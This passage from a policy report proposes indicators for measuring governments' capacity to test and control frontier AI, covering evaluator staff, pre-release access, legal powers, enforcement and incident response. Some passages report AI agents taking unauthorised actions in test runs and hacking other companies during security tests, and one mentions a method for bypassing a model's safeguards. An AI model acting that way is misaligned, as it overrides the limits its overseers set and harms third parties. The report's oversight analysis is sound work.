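| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state electronics research institute | Whether the host's researchers take part in tests |
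| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, in a university research centre | How much of the academics' time goes to government testing |
| India | AI Safety Institute, a hub that links universities and other partners | Which partners have tested a frontier model |

The American government renamed CAISI in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's new name and describes its mandate to lead unclassified evaluations. Classified testing happens elsewhere, so an index that covered only CAISSI would understate the American government's ability to test AI.

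Founding a body to examine frontier AI is easier than giving it the technical ability to do so. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it studied were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

Britain and the United States are a good worked example because their offices test models from the same companies. For the other six, a headcount would mean little until the assessor had answered the question in the last column. If India's institute has 15 university partners, for instance, counting their computer scientists would give a large number of people who may never have tested a frontier model.

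### Staff, money and computing power

| Indicator | Definition | Source | Cheapest fake | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Full-time equivalents who designed, ran or analysed a model evaluation in the past 12 months | Payroll and test logs | Give policy staff technical titles | Match the payroll to names in the logs, and ask a few people to repeat a test |
| Pay | Median pay of senior evaluators divided by median pay for similar work at frontier developers | Contracts and pay surveys | Quote the top of the pay scale | Use actual pay, and ask candidates why they declined offers |
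| Vacancies and turnover | Share of funded technical posts empty for over 90 days, and share of technical staff who left in the year | Personnel records | Abolish the empty posts | Compare with the posts in the previous year's budget |
| Budget | Money spent on testing in the year | Audited accounts | Present a multi-year total as annual, or include grants to others | Split spending by year and purpose |
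| Computing power | Hours of AI chips used for tests, on machines the office owns or has guaranteed access to | Usage logs | Cite a national supercomputer | Count only hours logged to named tests |

Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff. For the United States, the main sources are an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer.

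| | United Kingdom | United States (CAISI only) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Total staff less than a third of the UK institute's |
| Annual budget | Roughly $80–90 million, implied by comparisons with CAISI | $10 million, or $15 million with a loan |
| Head | Interim director, appointed in September 2025 | Acting director, who also runs NIST |

ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer gives the UK institute almost six times CAISI's funding. Both sources imply nearly the same British budget, and they differ mainly in how they treat a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. The loan pays for real tests, so the assessor should count it in the year's spending but mark it as temporary. IFP, an American think tank, judged CAISI's budget too small for its assigned tasks even with the loan included.

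Pay and vacancies show whether a state can hire the right people with its budget. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, described technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. An evaluator's salary therefore has to be compared with what those companies pay, since even a generous civil service salary may be a fraction of a developer's offer. Job advertisements are a convenient source for pay scales but a poor one for vacancies. The AI Security Institute's advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed in August 2026, shows that the institute was hiring, but not whether the post was new or had been empty for a year.

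A turnover rate can also hide the departures that matter most. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor resigned within months. In an office of 30 people these would count as only two departures, so an index should separately record each change of leadership and who made it. Asking only whether an institute has a permanent director would not distinguish this turnover from the British institute's use of an interim director.

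Computing power matters because a low-budget test can make a dangerous model look safe. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that a model's cyber risk should always be read alongside the test's computing budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model fails to break into a simulated network with $10 of computing per attempt but succeeds with $1,000. An office that can afford only the first test would honestly report that the model had failed. A reviewer can check for this problem by asking the office to double the budget a few times and see whether the model's results keep improving.

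Governments can easily inflate this indicator by counting national supercomputers. DSIT's accounts mention the launch of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, but a machine that many researchers share helps a testing office only for the hours the office can rely on. Reliable access is especially important when a developer gives the office a model at a few days' notice.

### Access before release

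| Indicator | Definition | Source | Cheapest fake | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Frontier releases tested beforehand, divided by all frontier releases in the year | Test logs and an independent list of releases | Count agreements instead of tests | Ask developers to confirm the dates |
| Days | Median working days with the final version before its release | Access logs | Start the clock when an earlier version arrives | Compare the version numbers |
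| Depth | Deepest access on a scale from 0 to 3 | Access agreements and test reports | Describe early use of the ordinary product as full access | Ask testers and the developer separately which safeguards were off |
| Basis | Law, contract or goodwill | Statutes and agreements | Point to a legal power that nobody has used | Find a refused request and see what happened next |

At level 0 on the depth scale, the office has access to the public interface after release, and at level 1 it has access to the same product before release. At level 2 it gets a version without some or all of the safeguards, and at level 3 it also sees internal material, such as the developer's own test results.

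DSIT reports that the UK institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That is a lot of experience, but measuring coverage also requires the total number of frontier models released in the same period. If developers released 32, testing 30 would mean 94 percent coverage; if they released 60, it would mean 50 percent. The figure also does not separate tests done before release from later ones.

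A true official statement about testing access can still leave out many frontier models. In July 2026 the British AI minister told Parliament that the institute receives pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Suppose these three companies made 12 of the year's 20 frontier releases. Testing all 12 would cover only 60 percent of the total. The other eight would include models from Chinese developers, which a Western office may be able to test only after release.

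CAISI has testing agreements with at least five AI developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda. An agreement doesn't show that testing took place, so these should not count toward coverage until CAISI or the developers confirm which models CAISI tested.

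The best public evidence on depth concerns OpenAI. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that when the UK institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it used versions trained to help with any request and could read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. That access would put the institute at level 3. In tests of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the institute again worked with some safeguards switched off, including filters that block hacking. But Mythos 5 was already in use by then, so that test doesn't show what access the institute had before the model's release.

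An assessor also has to record what the office tested. RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which adds components such as an interface, safety filters and data sources. An office that has examined only the model can't tell how it will behave as an agent with passwords and internet access. If the office has examined only the finished system, it may not know what the model could do without the filters.

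### What happens when a developer says no

The British institute's access to models before release depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had missed a major model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations did get access and that Anthropic gave no public explanation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released at about the same time, did go through the institute's pre-release tests.

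When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's pre-release testing, British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Another possible reason is that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs in July. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. That would not explain why American testers were treated differently, unless Anthropic thought their security was better. Whatever the reason, missing Mythos 5.1 did not change the institute's staff, budget or skills. One refusal barely changes a coverage rate calculated over 30 models, so the index should list refusals individually.

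The European Union has a firmer legal basis, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 only after months of talks, and at that point it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, which holds the legal power, so this was not a failed use of that power. But it shows why an assessor should not credit a whole government with access that the law grants to one of its offices.

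Britain has so far tested more than 30 models on a voluntary basis. It is better to score coverage by the tests that took place, even if no law required them, and to use the legal basis to judge how long that coverage is likely to last.

### The American framework for access up to 30 days before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to these models "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order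 rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

The order gives the United States up to 30 days with a frontier model before its release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. A developer that hands over its model the day before that release would also fit the wording. An index could easily misread the order as giving the United States the full 30 days with every frontier model.

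The framework that implements the order is not public, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its main points in August, citing people briefed by officials.

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The threshold is classified; reportedly only models whose weights are closed |
| How long does the government have? | Up to 30 days |
| Who reviews the models? | Reportedly officials from several offices |
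| Which version do they see? | Reportedly officials encouraged companies to send one close to release |
| Which companies take part, and on what terms? | Withheld |

Asking for a nearly finished version makes the test more relevant but leaves less time for it. Suppose a developer provides a model on 1 June, replaces it with a more capable one on 15 June, and releases the second model on 22 June. The government has had access for three weeks, but only one week with the model people will use. The index counts only the days in that week.

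The White House has refused to publish the framework, although it is not classified. TNW quoted an official as saying of unclassified documents, "That doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. In August, the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, legal authority and terms, then sued. It told the court in September that the agencies had not given a substantive answer. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that one unknown was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

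That last question affects other countries' scores. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the order as giving the American government an exclusive preview before any other trusted partner. If the terms bar earlier sharing with allies, the British institute could lose days of access because of a document British assessors can't read.

The legal basis is also hard to classify. The order calls the framework voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only. Developers saw the government use export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order, so they may doubt that they are free to decline. The best evidence that they are would be a developer that declined and then released its model without trouble. Until such a case is known, an index should record the basis as formally voluntary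 and the actual terms as withheld.

### Whether the tests find anything

| Indicator | Definition | Source | Cheapest fake | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New findings | Confirmed serious weaknesses that the developer had not recorded | Dated test reports and developers' records | Split one weakness into many trivial ones | Have an outsider grade severity and compare the dates |
| Changed releases | Releases that the developer delayed, restricted or altered because of a finding | Developers' records of changes | Take credit for a fix the developer had already planned | See whether the fix was in the plan before the report arrived |
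| Published methods | Share of tests that another team could repeat from the published account | Test reports and code | Publish the software but not the tasks or settings | Ask another team to try |
| Agreement | Share of repeated tests in which two offices' results differ by no more than chance would explain | Separate tests of the same version | Compare notes first | Have both offices submit results before seeing the other's |

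Both offices have found weaknesses that led to fixes. Burges Salmon reports that CAISI discovered two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The UK institute found more than a dozen in its work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. These counts do not measure which office is better at testing, because the UK institute was looking for ways round the safeguards while CAISI was attacking the agent's security. One vulnerability that lets an intruder take over a user's session may also matter more than several minor ones.

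More recent evidence favours the UK institute. According to Transformer, OpenAI, in the documents it published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic, in those for its Mythos and Fable models, credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. CAISI may have found less because its budget is smaller, but it may also have reported findings that the companies could not publish, or tested for different risks. Developers choose whom to credit, so an assessor should ask to see the evaluators' reports.

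Whether two testers' results agree depends partly on how many times each ran the test. In April 2026 the UK institute published its evaluation of an early version of Mythos, the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so few that its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 percent. A second office that saw six successes in ten would not have contradicted the first. The two offices would also need to give the model the same computing budget and tools for their results to be comparable. A joint assessment, such as the British and American one of Kimi K3, can't count as agreement, because two teams working together produce one result.

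Publishing methods makes it easier for others to repeat a test. The UK institute has publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations. But software alone is not enough to repeat a particular test, and publishing every task would let developers train their models to pass. An office can meet the definition by publishing its method with sample tasks and sharing the remaining tasks in confidence with other qualified testers, as long as those testers succeed in repeating the test.

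### Who decides what the testers may publish

The British institute published its warning about Mythos within a week of getting access, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. It also disclosed its own agents' misbehaviour in July, which embarrassed the institute as well as the developers. Both are good signs that it can publish unwelcome findings.

In the same summer, the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. NIST's page for the centre still announces an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after newspapers first reported the order. An index that counted announcements would show some activity, so it should record separately whether CAISI has published anything critical of a domestic developer since the order.

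Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

The British institute has made a similar move. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Assessors can judge political control better by asking who can block a report and whether they have done so. If they treated a place near the head of government as proof of such control, they would have to mark down both countries.

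### When secrecy is legitimate

Governments often should keep dangerous test results secret, and they can object that relying on published counts penalizes them for doing so. If the NSA has tested ten models in secret, an index that finds none will badly understate American capacity. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that a technology with real national-security risks calls for security measures, but he wants power shared among intelligence agencies, civilian agencies, and third parties outside government.

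However, much of what an index needs is safe to publish. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of evaluators, the annual budget or the legal basis of access. An office can wait until models are released before including them in its published count, so that the figure doesn't reveal an unreleased product. Britain already publishes its technical headcount and how many models it has tested, though it works on some of the same risks that the American agencies keep classified. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supports the NSA's role, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and alerts companies to unsafe foreign models.

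A third party with a security clearance can check the remaining evidence in confidence. The testing office would give this verifier a sealed, dated copy of each report on the day it finished the test, so that nobody could write one later to fill a gap. At the end of the year, the verifier would open a random sample and compare each report with the office's computing logs and the developer's record of access. The verifier would publish only the number of tests and whether the sample supported that number.

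The sample need not be large. Suppose an office reports 20 tests, five of which never took place. If the verifier checks eight at random, the chance of missing all five is:

(15/20) × (14/19) × (13/18) × … × (8/13) ≈ 0.05

So the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one invented test. If only one of the 20 were invented, the chance would fall to 40 percent, but an office gains little by inventing a single test.

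Choosing the verifier is harder than doing the calculations. A national audit office may already have staff with security clearances, but it may know little about AI. Another country's institute would have the skills, but peer reviewers are usually reluctant to criticise a partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators, because safety claims now depend on tests run by companies or by vendors they select. A government that chose and paid its own verifier would create the same problem. A similar body could instead assign verification teams from a list, each with an auditor and a technical specialist.

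If a government refuses even confidential verification, the index should publish a range, as it does for any other unknown answer. Suppose a state has documented tests of four of the year's 20 frontier releases and will neither confirm nor deny testing the rest. Its coverage is then between 20 and 100 percent. If a verifier confirmed that the state had tested 14 of the 20, without naming them, the bottom of the range would rise to 70 percent. Publishing a range therefore gives the government a reason to let the verifier in, and an office that has done no testing gets no credit for claiming that its work is secret.

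### What a headcount can tell

Staff counts can mislead because people can be on the payroll without doing the work, as in the Indian schools. CAISI also shows that a small office can be good. Transformer describes it as widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and its two findings in ChatGPT Agent fit that description. An index that scored headcount alone would encourage governments to hire evaluators who never see a model.

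The definition of technical staff reduces this problem by counting only people who have worked on a test in the past year. It doesn't measure how good they are, which the quality indicators address. Headcount is most useful for identifying offices that are too small. An office with two evaluators, however talented, can't test for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control at the same time. Once an office has enough staff to cover the main risks and several releases at once, additional staff should add little or nothing to the country's score.

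Staff figures also show a loss of capacity earlier than test results do. If half of an office's evaluators leave in November, its record for the year will still look excellent, because they will already have done most of the tests. The fall in coverage and findings will appear only in the next edition, and several more models may have been released by then.

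## Indicators of a state's ability to act on what it finds

If a testing office finds a dangerous model, someone needs the power to stop it. Besides testing, oversight involves two other tasks, compelling change and responding to incidents, and a state with excellent testers can still be weak at both.

### Legal powers and who controls them

| Indicator | Definition | Source | Cheapest fake | Check |
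|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | An authority can force a developer to hand over records about a frontier model | Statutes, and lawyers' answers about an imaginary case | Cite a power that covers only models on sale | Apply the power to a model that the developer uses only in-house |
| Delay, restrict or withdraw | An authority can order each step, scored separately | Statutes, and lawyers' answers about an imaginary case | Cite an emergency power that no court has examined | Ask which developers, users and copies an order would reach |
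| Trigger | Officials who can start and approve an order, and the evidence they need | Statutes and internal procedures | Name a committee that never meets | Time the officials in an exercise |
| Independence from developers | Share of decisions in which no deciding official had a financial tie to a developer | Declarations of interest | Declare the ties but let the officials decide anyway | Compare the declarations with the signatures |
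| Independence from politicians | Share of decisions in which no political leader altered the technical findings | Decision files | Write independence into the statute | See whether the authority treats similar models alike |

A state's power to delay a model's release should be scored separately from its power to withdraw the model, because withdrawal comes too late once anyone can download the weights. The last indicator covers only technical findings because how much risk to accept is a policy choice.

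### What the American order of 12 June reached

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day.

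The United States would get no credit for this action in an index that counts AI statutes, because the most likely legal basis was a general export law from 2018. The executive order of 2 June would not help, because it invokes no existing statutory authority for mandatory licensing, as Just Security points out.

The World Internet Conference's indicator on deployment control covers actual suspensions, but the June order probably would not change the American tier. American developers publish their access controls, which is enough for Tier C. If researchers also accepted a state law as requiring risk mitigation, the same documents would be enough for Tier B. The suspension would not raise the country to Tier A, because that tier also requires suspension arrangements that specifically cover AI.

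Anthropic's obedience is not enough to give the United States full marks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet it covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It also treated access to a model as a "release" of the technology, although users never see the weights or the source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges that reading. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority plausible, but notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such access.

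The order also did not prohibit access by American citizens or permanent residents, who lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. A developer with reliable nationality checks could have complied with the order and kept serving most of the domestic market. Lawyers answering an index's hypothetical case should therefore assume that the developer has such checks, then say whether any authority could still cut off everyone's access to the model.

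### Whether force without a settled procedure is capacity

The Commerce Department took only hours to remove a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Few governments could do that, and a definition of capacity that left it out would be too narrow. But the result depended on an untested reading of the law and on the company obeying the order while disputing it. If another developer went to court first and a judge suspended the order, the same letter would have no effect.

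Procedure adds to a state's capacity by making its actions repeatable. If officials agree in advance what evidence justifies an order, who signs it and how a developer can get it lifted, they can act faster the next time and defend the decision in court. Anthropic reported that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company could not have learned from it what to fix. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser whom PYMNTS quotes, blamed a lack of preparatory work and expert hiring. He served the previous administration, but an assessor could check his complaint against hiring records and internal procedures.

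Oversight also requires good technical judgement, and here the two sides disagree. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The paper also says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

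Anthropic is an interested party, and CAISI may have reached its view only after the order, so an assessor should ask for the technical advice that Commerce had on 12 June. If CAISI had advised against the order, the case would show that the state could compel a developer but its testers had little influence on the decision. If Commerce never asked CAISI, there was no link between judging and compelling.

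The order also raises doubts about independence. Rozenshtein reports that the government did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability, and that the defence secretary celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, the president had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. None of this proves that hostility caused the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat and the steps needed to remove it. Until it does, an index should record that the government has demonstrated a power to compel, but that the power is legally contested and the judgement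 behind its use is unverified.

### When a company holds back its own model

| Who decided | Example | Credit for the state |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved partners at its launch | None |
| The company, at the government's request | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners | Influence, recorded separately |
| The government, by binding order | Commerce cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Power to compel |

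All three models had restricted access at some point in June, so an index that counted restricted models would treat these decisions as equal. GPT-5.6 is the hardest to classify. OpenAI released it as a limited preview on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. His account is good evidence that the request changed the outcome. Twelve days later the administration approved a broad launch. If the action against Anthropic worked as an implicit threat, as the Center for American Progress argues, the request would have been less effective without that action.

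A government can easily claim credit for a release delay that the developer wanted for its own reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. The assessor should ask for the government's written request for the delay and for a release plan that the developer made before receiving it. If either is missing, the assessor should count the delay as the developer's own decision.

### Recording investigations and orders

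| Indicator | Definition | Source | Cheapest fake | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information demands | Binding demands that developers answered in full and on time, divided by all binding demands | Case files | Demand only what the company already publishes | Have a specialist compare the questions with the answers |
| Investigations | Formal investigations opened, closed with reasons, and still open, with their ages | Public register | Open many and close none | Follow a sample from start to finish |
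| Orders obeyed | Corrective orders that developers carried out by the deadline, divided by all corrective orders | Retests and inspections | Accept the developer's letter of confirmation | Repeat the test that exposed the fault |
| Time to decision | Median days from the first credible evidence to a decision with reasons, including a decision not to act | Dated messages and decisions | Start the clock when the formal case opens | Find the first message about the problem |

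The European Commission has broader powers than Commerce used in June. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that officials may request technical records, examine models, question company staff and order changes. The Commission also added 38 people to its AI Office and opened a whistleblower channel, according to Fortune (2026).

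Its first big case came immediately. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its technology had hacked another company, and Anthropic that its models had hacked three more during security tests. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both developers by 31 July. In October, Constantin (2026) relayed a report that the AI Office was investigating them, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, 128 days after the talks became public. Formal probes could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

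One index could credit the EU with two investigations and another with none, depending on whether they count preliminary inquiries. Listing formal investigations and preliminary inquiries in separate columns would avoid the confusion. The companies' replies suggest that the Commission can get answers, but an assessor would have to read the questions to judge whether the answers were complete.

Times to decision can be compared only between cases of similar severity, and only if the danger is still present in both or already past in both. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's launch, while the model was in public use. The Commission appears much slower, but the hacking in its case happened in tests that were already over. It also faces a legal obstacle, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

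The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a general regulator, can demand information without an AI statute. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies in a consumer-protection inquiry. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. An index of AI laws would miss this power too. The subpoenas show that the FTC can ask binding questions, but they should earn more credit only when the agency gets answers and acts on them. Its legal question is also narrower than the one an AI safety institute would ask, because a company can describe a dangerous model honestly without deceiving consumers.

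China controls many AI services before they reach the public. Under rules from 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Developers who build an application on an already filed model can register the application with a local office. An index that counted every filing and registration as enforcement would make China look extremely active, but one filed model can support dozens of registered applications.

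More useful figures would be how many services the regulator refused or sent back for changes, and how many launched without filing. China's 2023 rules do not cover models withheld from the Chinese public, so even a complete filing record would omit a company's in-house use of a frontier model. The assessment also covers politically forbidden content, and an approval does not by itself show that officials tested a model's ability to attack computer networks. The regulator shares its organisation with a Communist Party office, which gives it strong power to compel but little independence from political direction.

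### Why enforcement counts need a denominator and a severity grade

An authority may bring few cases because companies obey the rules or because it never looks for breaches, and one that brings many may be spending its time on late paperwork. In the invented example below, an outside audit has found every breach in two countries, so each authority's cases can be compared with the breaches that occurred.

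| | Country K | Country L |
|---|---|---|
| Minor breaches, and how many led to action | 80, of which 38 | 20, of which 0 |
| Serious breaches, and how many led to action | 20, of which 2 | 6, of which 5 |
| Total enforcement actions | 40 | 5 |
| Actions as a share of all breaches | 40% | 19% |
| Actions weighted by severity (minor 1, serious 10) | 58 | 50 |
| Actions as a share of serious breaches | 10% | 83% |

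Country K has eight times as many cases as Country L, but it ignores 18 of its 20 serious breaches. K still leads, by 40 percent to 19 percent, when the measure adds a denominator but doesn't grade severity. It also leads, by 58 points to 50, when the measure grades severity but has no denominator, because K had many more breaches to act on. Only the last row, which uses both, shows that L deals with most of its dangerous cases and K does not.

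Assessors rarely know the total number of breaches. They can estimate it by inspecting a random sample of duties and repeating some of the authority's own checks, as the New York State Comptroller did for New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Inspections also help explain why a country has no cases. Suppose two authorities have never issued an order, but one has made 30 random checks and found no breach, while the other has made no checks. If companies in the first country were breaching 10 percent of their duties, the chance of 30 clean checks would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. Widespread breaches are therefore unlikely there, provided the inspectors can recognise a breach. The assessor can test that by giving them a file with a known breach. The index should record the second country's breach rate as unknown.

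Severity grades can be disputed, as the case of Fable 5 shows. After the order, Anthropic proposed four criteria for grading a method of bypassing a model's safeguards: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The criteria are sensible, but the developer should not do the grading. By Anthropic's account, the June method would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same, while Sacks's description implies a high score. An index should send each case to two outside specialists, with the names of the country and the company removed, and publish how often they disagree.

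### Responding to incidents

| Indicator | Definition | Source | Cheapest fake | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | Publicly known serious incidents that reached the authority before they became public, divided by all publicly known serious incidents | Case log and public incident databases | Log incidents after reading about them in the news | Compare the dates |
| Time to notification | Median hours from the developer's discovery to its report | Developer's internal messages and the case log | Start the clock when lawyers classify the event | Find the first internal alert |
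| Published reviews | Share of serious incidents with a published account of the cause within six months | Review reports | Publish a press summary | Ask another developer's engineers whether they could use it |
| Exercises | Exercises in the past two years in which officials had to draft and approve an order | Observers' notes | Hold a seminar, or give out the script | Add a surprise during the exercise |
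| Faults fixed | Faults from incidents and exercises that stayed fixed in a retest, divided by all such faults | Retest results | Close the file | Repeat the conditions that exposed the fault |

The July hacks show why the first indicator needs exact dates. OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about the hacks, but the incidents would count only if the officials heard before the public did. When reporting is voluntary, developers can decide both when to report and what to leave out. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal think tank LawAI called voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient and argued for mandatory reporting, backed by the ability to investigate serious incidents.

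Publicly known incidents are only part of the total, but they can help to estimate the rest. Suppose the authority received 12 reports of serious incidents, public databases list 20, and eight appear in both. If the two lists were independent, the total would be about:

12 × 20 ÷ 8 = 30

The authority would then have heard of 12 incidents out of 30, or 40 percent, which is also its share of the public ones (8 out of 20). But the two lists are unlikely to be independent, because a developer has little reason to hide an incident that its victims will probably publicise. The incidents that reach the databases are therefore also the most likely to reach the authority, so the true total is probably above 30 and the authority's share below 40 percent. A country could also look good because its press is weak and the public list is short, so the index should include the number of incidents beside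 the percentage.

The June case provides some evidence of a repair. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI tested the new safeguards. For a full score, the assessor would also need CAISI's results and a test with variations on the technique, since blocking one set of prompts may leave the underlying weakness in place. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US lifted the controls on the basis of Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises. The promise to report is the easiest to check, because an assessor can compare the company's records of malicious activity with what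 the government received.

Exercises matter most for states that have not yet faced a serious incident, but holding one is weak evidence that a state can respond well. Under the World Internet Conference's rules, a country reaches Tier A for emergency response if it has a plan that covers AI, has an arrangement for coordination between agencies, and has held one exercise, even if officials learned nothing from it. An AI agent can attack a computer in another country as easily as one at home, but only seven of the 24 countries have a relatively stable arrangement for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders.

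A useful exercise would start with an alert late on a Friday, which is when the Commerce letter reached Anthropic. Officials would have to find the responsible lawyer, get technical advice and draft an order against a developer that refuses to cooperate. Observers would list every fault and check for the same ones in a second exercise a few months later. If the first exercise exposed ten faults and the ministry reported fixing nine, but four of those nine reappeared, the score would be 50 percent instead of 90.

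## Combining indicators into a score

After measuring staff, tests, powers and exercises, the producer of an index has dozens of figures in different units. The OECD handbook, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out steps, in order, for turning these figures into a score. The producer first deals with missing data, then rescales the indicators, weights and combines them, and tests how much the score depends on those choices.

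Two invented countries illustrate the effect of each choice. Country A has strict laws but is weak in the other two areas, scoring 90 for law, 20 for resources and 10 for practice. Country B scores 45, 50 and 50 in the same areas.

### Missing evidence

Suppose a third country, C, scores 80 for law and 60 for resources but keeps all records of its tests and orders secret. Similar countries average 30 for practice. The producer has four options.

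| Treatment | Practice score used | C's average |
|---|---|---|
| Count missing evidence as zero | 0 | 46.7 |
| Use the average of similar countries | 30 | 56.7 |
| Leave practice out | None | 70 |
| Report a range | 0 to 100 | 46.7 to 80 |

Country B averages 48.3, so Country C ranks below it under the first treatment and above it under the second and third. Under the fourth, their order can't be determined.

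Filling the gap with an average is called imputation:

missing value = sum of similar countries' values ÷ number of those countries

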